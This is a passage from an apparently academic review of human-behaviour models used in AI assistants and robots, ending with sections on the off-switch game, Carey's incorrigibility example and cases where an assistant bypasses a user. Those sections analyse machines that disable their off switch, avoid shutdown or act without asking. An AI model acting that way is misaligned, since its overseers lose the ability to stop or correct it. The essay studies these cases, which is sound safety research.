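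The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and DeepSeek-R1's rule didn't. They call this method scientific regret minimisation, where "regret" means a gap in predictive accuracy rather than lost value. In one case, the first and fourth experts recommended product A, the other three recommendations went to product B, and the participant chose A. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two rules, one that counts recommendations and one that gives each expert half the weight of the expert above. The average favours A in this case if the second rule makes up more than 80 per cent of it. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the new model scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and DeepSeek-R1's rule 181.7.

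This is a good answer to the charge that a black box can't contribute to theory, since the final model is as accurate as Centaur and simple enough to write in a few lines. Finding such a model may not require Centaur, though. Oh and Gobet describe GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes cognitive models as readable computer code. Those models matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade models.

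### Predicting from habit

Other critics suspected that Centaur relied on shortcuts. For example, if someone has pressed C eight times in a row, a program can predict another C without information about what C does. In tests on four experiments each, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when its input contained only the earlier choices, and Liu and Ding (2025) found much the same when they removed the instructions.

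Oh and Gobet extended these tests to 27 experiments, using eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's improvement over guessing remained when they removed parts of the input.

| Input | Share of the improvement that survived |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with placeholders for what people saw and won | −0.12 |
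| Minimal instructions and earlier choices only | −0.26 |

A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models use what participants saw and were told, not just their earlier choices. Shuffling the earlier trials also had sensible effects. It barely changed their models' predictions in a task where the order was irrelevant, but did change them in one where each offer depended on the previous answer.

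The conclusion is plausible, but the negative figures suggest that missing information was not the only problem, since a model that only lacked information could fall back on guessing. These models made confident errors, perhaps because they had not been trained on inputs full of placeholders. Retraining them on the reduced inputs would give a fairer estimate of how well habit alone predicts people's choices.

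Oh and Gobet didn't run these tests on Centaur itself. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested the original model on nine studies of how programmers understand code. Centaur matched people's answers more closely than Llama did, gained more from information about the task, and depended less on earlier responses. This is some evidence against the claim that Centaur relies on shortcuts, and it comes from a very different field than slot machines.

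### Smaller models, familiar experiments

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Their scores are averages over 38 tasks, so they aren't comparable with the 0.44 in *Nature*. Their reproduction of Centaur scored 0.524. A model with 600 million parameters improved from 0.731 to 0.528 with training, and reached 0.513 with larger adapters. A model small enough to run on a laptop therefore predicts people as well as Centaur when the participants are new but the experiments were used in training.

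Larger models still do better on new experiments. On 18 experiments outside Psych-101, the eight main models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. A general model with 14 billion parameters and no training on Psych-101 scored 0.869, and only three of the fourteen trained models beat it. An assistant that must understand people at home or at work will mostly face situations that no psychologist has turned into an experiment, so performance on new experiments is the more relevant test.

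### The forecast and the mistake

Even a perfect forecast of what people will do leaves open what they want. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a diner in a canteen will take chips with a probability of 0.7. This is a sum over everything the diner might prefer:

$$P(c \mid s) = \sum_{R} P(c \mid R, s)\,P(R)$$

Here c is the choice, s the situation and R a possible reward function. Centaur estimates the left-hand side, but an observer who wants to infer preferences needs the separate terms on the right. The 0.7 probability of choosing chips fits both a canteen where 70 per cent of diners prefer chips and everyone takes what they prefer, and one where everyone prefers salad but gives in to chips seven times out of ten. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that an observer could not tell the two canteens apart from predictions of choices, however accurate they were.

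The choice between products A and B shows how hard it can be to identify a mistake. If we score each product by adding up the reliabilities of the experts who recommended it, B wins by 2.1 to 1.5, and choosing A looks like an error. But suppose each reliability is the chance that an expert who favours one product is right, and the experts err independently. Then the first expert's recommendation multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, the second and third divide them by 4 and by 2.33, and the fourth makes no difference because that expert recommended both. A then has a 0.49 probability of being the better product, so choosing it is almost as good as choosing B. Centaur's forecast is the same whichever calculation we use to judge the choice.

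Psych-101 contains some evidence about mistakes, because many of the instructions give participants a goal. If the goal is to earn points, a researcher can count a choice that was likely to earn fewer points as an error. This resembles Shah and colleagues' method of learning a person's biases from tasks with known rewards. But some participants may have cared more about finishing quickly than about points. The data also don't link a person's choices across experiments, so they can't show whether someone who is careless with slot machines is also careless with her savings.

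### More rational than people are

Most assistants predict people's behaviour using a general language model, which learned about human behaviour mainly from text, rather than a model like Centaur. Liu and colleagues asked five language models from 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 of Peterson's problems. The table compares the predictions of one of them, GPT-4o, with the gamble that had the higher average payoff and with what people actually chose.

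| | Correlation with the higher average payoff | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | 1 |

Reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions somewhat more like people's choices, but far more like those of somebody who always takes the better-paying gamble. For three of the other models, it also increased the average squared error. One likely cause is that the models gave the same answer every time when they reasoned. If 65 per cent of people choose the better-paying gamble, a model that always predicts that choice is right about the majority but wrong about the other 35 per cent. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

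Liu and colleagues then tested the inference from choices to preferences. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two other sweets together is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking, with reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with a rational model's. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with the rational model's. So people also interpret each other as more rational than they are, as Baker and colleagues suspected in discussing the food-truck experiments.

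This error is hard to notice because human judges tend to make it too. Suppose a customer has kept an overpriced phone contract for six years, perhaps because she dreads the paperwork. An assistant that assumes she is rational will infer that she values something about the contract, such as the coverage, and a human reviewer will probably find that reasonable. To discover that an assistant overestimates how rational people are, a developer therefore has to compare its predictions with records of what people did.

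It is unclear whether the finding holds for the models of 2026, because newer studies mostly test how language models choose for themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), leading models that reason before answering chose between gambles almost as someone calculating average payoffs would. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that such models maximise expected gains unless the instructions steer them away from doing so. Liu and colleagues found that models' own choices followed a similar pattern to their predictions of people's choices, with GPT-4o's own choices correlating at 0.90 with the higher average payoff. That is a reason to suspect that newer models still overestimate people's rationality. But stronger models may also have learned enough from the literature on loss aversion to apply it when predicting someone else's choices.

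By contrast, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, although large ones often answered questions about beliefs rationally. However, the large models named in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which appears to report the same study, include GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so they are no newer than those Liu and colleagues tested.

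In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes models match human behaviour less well, whatever their size or family. Liu and colleagues had already proposed training separate models, one to behave as people do and another to behave as people expect an assistant to. The first model might correctly predict that the customer will keep her phone contract for a seventh year, but the second would still have to find out whether she wants help to leave it.

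## Robots that work beside people

A robot that shares a kitchen or a road with people needs a model of them to infer what they want and predict where they will move. Every such model has some errors, so roboticists have studied how much harm these errors do and how a robot could detect them.

### How much a small error costs

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a robot with a nearly correct human model can still, in the worst case, infer a very wrong reward function. The paper measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the ratio of each action's probability under the person's true behaviour to its probability under the model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over what the person really does. When actions vary continuously, any divergence, however small, and any set of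 observations are together consistent with a possible person who wants something very different from what the robot infers.

The proof constructs this person by altering her behaviour at exactly the actions the robot saw. For example, she might like dim light and have a dimmer switch that she can set anywhere between dark and full brightness. Her one quirk is that she is a billion times as likely to choose the brightest trillionth of the dial's range as any other part of the same size. She still chooses it only about once in a thousand times, so a model that leaves out the quirk describes her almost perfectly. But if the robot sees only that setting, it will infer that she likes bright light.

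Hong and colleagues tried to rule out bad luck by requiring that the robot see only the person's most probable actions. But on a continuous dial, the most probable setting can be one the person hardly ever chooses. They think such cases are unlikely in practice, which seems right, because people's real quirks don't coincide with whichever actions a robot has recorded.

Under milder conditions, the damage stays proportionate:

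$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ* are the numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ are the robot's estimates of them. π* is the person's true behaviour, and π̃ is the model of it. The constant c comes from the main condition, strong log-concavity, which both π* and π̃ must satisfy. This means roughly that as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less likely to be chosen never becomes more likely again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes her switch to vanilla.

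For the café customer with β at 1, who prefers one drink to the other by at most one unit, c is about 0.2. If the human model has a divergence of 0.01, the typical error in the inferred preference is at most 0.32 units. If the divergence falls to 0.0025, the limit is 0.16 units. The bound applies to the squared error, so the divergence has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve the limit.

The condition can fail even in simple settings. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the value of stepping up in a small grid is the larger of θ and 10 − θ, so stepping up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They also assume that the data identify a single reward function, so their bound doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny error about discounting can ruin the inference.

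The bound can also be too loose to use. In one simulated test, the reward parameter was between 1 and 4 and the true discount factor was 0.98. For a walker who discounts at 0.97, the theorem guarantees only a divergence below 500. The case for optimism therefore depends more on the experiments, in which simulated people undervalued the future, underestimated their chance of slipping or misjudged the thrust of a spacecraft. In all of them, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the reward.

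In the test on human data, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft on to a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from the steering. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect play would put the pad in the wrong place. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the ten players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then gave the program several human models, each combining near-perfect play with the network's play in a different proportion. As the network's share rose, the error in the pad's inferred position fell, and no small error in the human model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

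However, the test made improvement easy because each better model was a step directly towards the correct one. In practice, a researcher who corrects one bias may leave another that had been offsetting it. The reward was also a single number representing where to land, whereas most people care about more than one thing.

### What a short-sighted driver reveals

People's biases can make their preferences easier to infer, if the robot models the biases correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who has to merge between two other cars. A far-sighted driver merges whether or not she likes going fast, because that is the best plan in either case. A short-sighted driver merges if she doesn't care much about speed, but otherwise she tries to overtake the car in front by going off the road. A robot that knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore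 learn a good deal about her taste for speed from what she does, whereas it would learn nothing about a far-sighted driver's.

In one simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions, and the robot initially assigned a probability of 0.25 to the right one. After the robot had watched her, that probability was typically still 0.25 if she planned seven steps ahead, but it rose to 0.44 if she planned five and 0.50 if she planned three.

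Chan and colleagues found similar effects in 20 small, randomly generated environments. They tested eight departures from rationality, such as optimism, overestimating one's control over events and caring only about the best moment of an experience. Seven of these, each at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. Even the random errors of the softmax rule can help, for example when a recommender infers a film viewer's tastes.

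The benefit disappears if the robot has the wrong model. Suppose a walker can take a nearby prize worth 2 or a distant one worth either 4 or 1, and the robot considers 4 and 1 equally likely. The distant prize is worth 4, but she is too short-sighted to consider it and takes the nearby one. A robot that assumes softmax choice with β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 0.12 if the distant prize is worth 4, and 0.73 if it is worth 1. After three such walks, the robot's probability that the distant prize is worth 4 falls to 0.004, whereas it would have stayed at 0.5 if the robot had ignored her.

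Chan and colleagues repeatedly found that a robot could do worse by assuming a biased person was noisily rational than by making no inference at all. But it often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness with the wrong formula than when it ignored short-sightedness.

These experiments used only simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that they could not have checked the inferences against real people's reward functions, because they would have needed a human model to identify those functions. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. That might work for a driving simulator, but people would have to imitate the bias in exactly the form the robot expects.

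### Surprise as a warning

A robot can benefit from a better model of a person only if it or its designers can tell that its current one is failing. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses β, a parameter in the softmax rule, as a simple sign of failure. Engineers usually fix β in advance and treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues have the robot estimate β as it watches the person, and they treat it as a measure of how well the model explains her behaviour.

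Suppose a woman is crossing a room where a drone is flying, and the drone's model assumes she is heading for the door. At each step she can go in one of four directions. Under the confident model, with a high β, she steps towards the door with probability 0.91 and in each other direction with probability 0.03. Under random choice, with β at 0, each direction has a probability of 0.25. The drone starts by giving the two models equal probability. If she steps sideways, the probability of the confident model falls to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.25), or 0.11. A second sideways step lowers it to 0.014.

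She may be avoiding some spilt coffee, which the drone can't detect or infer from her steps. But the probability it gives to a step towards the door has fallen from 58 per cent to 26 per cent, barely more than chance, so it has to leave room on every side of her. If she then turns back towards the door, the confident model's probability rises to 72 per cent after four steps.

In practice, the system tracks about ten values of β and gradually discounts older observations. It rejects any flight path with more than a 1 per cent chance of a collision at any one moment. This check is lenient, because a path with ten moments at 0.9 per cent each would pass, though its total risk could be as high as 9 per cent. Fisac and colleagues reply that the drone keeps replanning, so it rarely has to complete a path whose risk is growing.

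They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings, and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive drone with one that had β fixed at 0.05, and so always treated its model as unreliable, and one that had β fixed at 10, and so always treated it as reliable. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three did about equally well. When people had to walk round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer. The adaptive drone also reached its destination sooner. In the third setting, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

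The two fixed values are at opposite extremes, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the adaptive drone would be than one with a moderate β. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone, though Fisac and colleagues flew a real one around a person as a demonstration.

### Corrections the robot can't explain

With the same method, a robot can detect that it has misunderstood its task. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee over a table. The arm could consider only three features of its movement, including its distance from the table and from a laptop. It inferred β together with the weight the person gave each feature. If β was low whatever the weights, none of the robot's hypotheses explained what the person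 was doing.

Bobu and colleagues had twelve people guide the robot arm by hand. When the task was to keep the coffee away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights, with a high β, from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, the robot inferred a low β for every set of weights. Distance from the person was not among its features, and a low β is how the method should indicate such a gap.

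The warning sometimes failed when the person started in a different position. Some people's paths away from their bodies now also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting the laptop. Others took a short route past the laptop, and β stayed low. The robot could therefore fail to detect that it lacked a feature whenever that feature happened to vary with one it had.

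The opposite error occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's height along the whole path, so the best demonstration by that measure was to lower the cup at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually because that felt more natural, but the robot treated this as carelessness. It couldn't identify the aim from a single demonstration, but it could from all twelve together.

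People often correct a robot with a push instead of demonstrating the whole task. For this case, Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here u is the push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features in the same way, k is the number of joints the push can act on, and λ is the penalty on effort. With k at 7 and λ at 1, if a push of 5 would have been enough, a push of 5.1 gives a β of 3.5 and a push of 8 gives 0.09. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it straight down. If she is trying to stop it tipping, she may lower it by accident, but she will push mostly in other directions and so use more force than lowering it requires.

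Another twelve people each gave the arm a single push during a movement. β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). The robot can use this estimate to decide how much to learn from a push, updating its weights in full if the push is easy to explain and leaving them almost unchanged if not. In one example, when a person was straightening the cup, a robot with a fixed β repeatedly changed its estimate of how close to the table she wanted the cup, and its arm swung up and down.

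Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people correct robots with fixed and estimated β on four tasks. The researchers knew the right answer because they had shown each person the movement to teach. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which their paper extends, reports a user study with a robot arm in which the more cautious way of learning reduced unintended changes. In questionnaires, people's ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted, or understood how they wanted it done, did not differ significantly. This is unsurprising, since a robot that doesn't know about spilling can avoid learning the wrong lesson but still can't learn to hold the cup upright.

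A low β can also result from either a clumsy teacher or an incomplete list of features. The difference hardly matters for the drone, which should keep its distance in either case. The arm's owner, however, needs either more practice or a robot with another feature, and she can't tell which from β alone. Horter and colleagues' method for chatbots also gives suspect judgements a lower β, but it relies on a known bias to identify them. Bobu and colleagues add that a robot with more features can explain almost any single push, so it needs more pushes to discover that no single explanation fits them all.

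### Cups, risk and prospect theory

If the model fails in a predictable direction, engineers can replace it with one that allows for the bias. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) did this with cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 revision of Kahneman and Tversky's theory. In the revised theory, people distort the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, rather than the probability of each outcome separately. They compared a "risk-aware" softmax model, which uses the theory's values, with the usual noisy-rational model.

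In the first study, 30 people recruited online imagined driving a hire car towards a yellow light. If they ran a red light they would get a $500 ticket, and if they stopped they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the risk and whether they had only eight seconds to decide. Most people chose to stop whether the light had a 95 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of turning red, although at 5 per cent it was better on average to keep going. When one option was much better than the other, participants chose it 93 per cent of the time, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their choices.

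The noisy-rational model cannot predict that most people will choose the worse option, whatever the value of β. The risk-aware model fitted people's choices much better when the risk was 5 per cent, and the two models did about equally well when it was 95 per cent.

A self-driving car turning left across these drivers' path would need such a prediction. If it assumed noisy rationality when the risk was low, it would predict that they would keep going, so it would wait and lose a few seconds. Predicting that a driver would stop when she was about to speed up would be far more dangerous. Kwon and colleagues tested that case only with simulated drivers, and the risk-aware model again predicted their behaviour better.

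In the second study, a person and a robot arm built a tower from five cups. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The noisy-rational robot therefore predicted that people would build the unstable tower. Most of the 50 people in an online version chose the stable one.

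Prospect theory predicts this choice only if its parameters suit the task. With an α of 0.88 and a γ of 0.7, the unstable tower has a subjective value of 15.4 and the stable one 14.0, because people give a 20 per cent chance too much weight. With Imai and colleagues' averages of 0.67 and 0.68, the values are 5.8 and 7.4, so the stable tower has the higher value. Kwon and colleagues avoided the problem by fitting the parameters to people's choices. But they then scored both models on the same choices, and the risk-aware model's extra parameters let it match almost any split of choices between two towers, so its better fit is weak evidence for the theory.

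The laboratory part of the study is more informative because it measured whether the prediction helped. Ten people practised with the robot, then built one tower with each version. They built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The noisy-rational robot often reached for the cup they wanted and had to change course. With the risk-aware robot, people finished significantly sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also felt they had worked more efficiently, though their preference for that robot was only marginally significant.

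A robot that had remembered which tower people built during practice might have done as well. Prospect theory would be more useful if a robot could use it to predict choices between towers it had never seen, but the experiment didn't test this. The robot would also need to know each tower's points and chance of collapse, which are rarely so clear outside a laboratory.

The robot only had to help with whichever tower the person chose. Unlike an agent that trades on someone's behalf, it didn't need to determine whether avoiding the risk was a mistake.

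### Asking about what the lesson left out

People also teach robots badly because they can't attend to everything at once. Someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug may avoid the laptop but forget about the person sitting beside it. A robot that assumes the demonstrations reflect everything the teacher cares about may then infer that the teacher doesn't mind how close the mug comes to people.

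An earlier paper from the same group as *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looked for such gaps in the variation between demonstrations. It also used a language model to identify features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then explained what it was unsure about and asked for more demonstrations. But this means more work for someone who has already found demonstrating difficult, so the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* shows her two movements and asks which she prefers.

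The robot first corrects what it learned from the demonstrations. It keeps its conclusions about features the person taught well, discards those about features she neglected, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most.

The correction can reduce the number of answers the robot needs. Suppose that someone who cares about the distance to people would choose the more distant of two paths 95 per cent of the time, and someone who doesn't care would choose it half the time. If the careless demonstrations have left the robot with a probability of only 0.05 that she cares, she has to choose the more distant path five times in a row before that probability exceeds 0.5. If the robot discards that estimate and starts from 0.5, one such choice raises the probability to 0.66. The robot would learn almost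 nothing from asking about the laptop, because it can already predict her answer.

Each question can also come with an explanation that the robot is unsure about the distance to people and a request that she focus on that. The robot then interprets her answer with a separate β for each feature, and sets β to zero for the features it didn't mention, which amounts to assuming that she ignored them.

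In two simulated settings, a stove and a desk with coffee, the corrected starting point raised the robot's reward by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with standard question selection. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Explanations helped less consistently. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the robot's performance peaked after a few explained questions and then declined. Answers about distance to people don't show how much that distance matters relative to other features, and the robot began to give it too much weight.

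In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the reward the robot recovered after ten questions, and together they improved it more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But people did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and some disliked having to focus on one feature. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise that feature over the others, a problem that also appeared in the simulation.

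The study tested the method under easier conditions than a real kitchen would present. Merker and colleagues told participants what the robot should prioritise and told the robot which features the teaching had neglected. In practice, the robot would have to detect the neglected features itself, and in the simulations it sometimes discarded a good conclusion by mistake. They also compared the questions with demonstrations from a separate group of 12 people. Answering questions was much less physically demanding than giving demonstrations, but the difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

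MAPLE (2025), which Merker and colleagues cite, also tries to make the questions easier, using language models to choose them and to help people answer. In Merker and colleagues' own method, the robot can ask only about features already on its list. If a cat wanders into the kitchen and the list doesn't include cats, the robot won't ask how far to keep a knife from one. If the owner pushes the arm away from the cat, a low β might show that the list is incomplete, but she would still have to find a way to tell the robot why she pushed it.

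## The off-switch game and deference to a fallible person

An owner can push a robot arm away from her cat only if the arm gives way. A machine built to achieve an objective may have a reason to resist being stopped because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when a machine does better by leaving a person able to switch it off, in *The Off-Switch Game*.

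In the off-switch game, the machine has a plan but is unsure how much the plan is worth to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling the switch if necessary, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch the machine off.

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine has to learn from what she does. If she presses the switch, the machine has evidence that its plan was bad. A power cut would also stop the machine, but it would not be evidence about the plan.

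### A non-refundable holiday

Suppose an assistant has found a non-refundable holiday. The trip is worth +10 to its owner if she would enjoy it and −10 if she wouldn't, and the assistant puts the chance that she would at 0.6. Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If she always judges correctly, showing her the offer first is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, because she turns down any holiday she wouldn't enjoy.

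The machine's incentive to defer is the difference between deferring and the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Here U is the plan's value to the person, and π(U) is the probability that she lets a plan of that value go ahead. For the holiday, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges perfectly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

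The incentive to ask shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure that its owner would enjoy the trip, booking is worth 9 and deferring 9.5, so half a unit of inconvenience would cancel the benefit of asking. If it is completely sure, it gains nothing by asking, and it expects to do worse if the owner might wrongly say no.

### Toddlers and other supervisors

If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the holiday is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which beats booking at once only if e is below 0.4. If the assistant is 95 per cent sure the holiday is good, deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e and the limit falls to 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the assistant should defer only if the owner is wrong less often than the assistant's best guess.

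That rule is clearly right in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off switch.

The kind of error also matters, because only wrongful refusals can make deferring worse than booking at once. If the owner approves every holiday, good or bad, deferring is worth 2, the same as booking at once. If she rejects every bad holiday but also more than two thirds of the good ones, the assistant would do better to book without asking.

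For most of their analysis of fallible people, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the softmax rule, which makes serious mistakes rare. With β at 0.1, the owner would misjudge a holiday worth plus or minus 10 about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth plus or minus 100 less than once in 20,000 times. This assumption is generous, since a toddler doesn't become a better judge of driving as the road gets more dangerous. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the softmax assumption, allows for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

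### Too sure, or not sure enough

A machine can misjudge both its plan and its owner. The table gives the value of each choice when the owner errs 20 per cent of the time.

| True chance that the holiday is good | Booking at once | Deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 7.5 |

If the true chance is 0.6 but the assistant puts it at 0.95, it books without asking and its owner loses 2 on average. A low opinion of her judgement has the same effect. If the assistant wrongly assumes she decides no better than a coin toss, it values deferring at 1 and books without asking.

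Making every machine very unsure of itself would be a poor remedy. An assistant that puts the chance at 0.6 when it is 0.95 defers and leaves its owner 1.5 worse off. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a stronger incentive to defer reduced the value a machine could produce, and the loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, that a machine acting on an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her instructions literally.

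Deference can also end quickly. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that the holiday is good, and its owner, who errs 20 per cent of the time, approves it. The probability rises to 0.86. If the same offer came up again, the assistant's own guess would be wrong only 14 per cent of the time, less often than hers, so it would book without asking. That is sensible if its model of her is right, but it also stops the assistant from collecting evidence that might show the model is wrong.

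Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the person is the machine's only source of information. If the assistant could read her diary and learn exactly what the holiday was worth, for a penalty of 1, it would earn 5. Deferring to someone who errs more than 10 per cent of the time would earn less than that, so the assistant would do better to read the diary and decide without her.

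### A sign error

These calculations assume that the machine's probabilities are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for the framework of assistance games.)

In his example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. Only the person knows which. One machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Since both are better than 1, it takes the risky action whatever she orders. It can learn from a shutdown order which value applies, but neither gives it a reason to stop. The loss of 50 occurs one time in twenty, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could gain from the working machines.

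Engineers could instead wire the machine to obey the switch regardless of its calculations. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine that can avoid the situations in which the switch works will do so. Carey also considers rewarding the machine for shutting down. If the reward is large, machines without the fault shut down too and do nothing useful. If it exactly matches what the machine expected to gain by carrying on, even a slight advantage in avoiding the switch, such as being able to reuse its parts, will make the machine avoid it.

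A defender of the off-switch game could reply that the faulty machine wasn't uncertain enough. Suppose it gave a probability of 0.1 to having the sign wrong, and expected a mistaken shutdown order only once in a hundred times. A shutdown order would then raise that probability to about 0.85, and the machine would do best to stop. Carey answers that designers would have to include every error that could matter, then implement the reasoning without bugs. That requirement seems too demanding for a safety device meant for when everything else has failed. He argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module is correct.

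### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that even a well-designed machine should sometimes bypass a perfectly rational person.

In the main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each one.

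| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth 2. Together they earn 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, they earn 1.75, because the user can infer from the question that the code is new and refuse if her system is old.

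Giving the user more information can even make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask when the user knows only the first digit of the version number. When she knows the full number, it should run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

If the assistant could tell her exactly what it knew, it could always defer without loss, and in the first example they would earn 2. But Garber and colleagues show that when the channel is limited, allowing the assistant one extra message can change it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

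The assistant bypasses the user only when doing so raises her payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem because the payoff may not capture everything she cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### What the author of an objective meant

Carey's objection means that designers need a machine that is uncertain about the right things. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose deriving that uncertainty from the written objective. They treat the objective as evidence of what its author wanted, and interpret it based on the situations she had in mind when writing it.

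In their example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favours speed and penalises crossing grass. The robot then encounters lava. Her function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

The method applies the softmax rule to Alice's choice of reward function:

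$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

Here r̃ is the function she wrote, r* is the one she has in mind, M̃ is the environment she was designing for, and ξ is the path the robot takes there when it follows r̃. She is likely to write a function if it produces behaviour in that environment that she would like.

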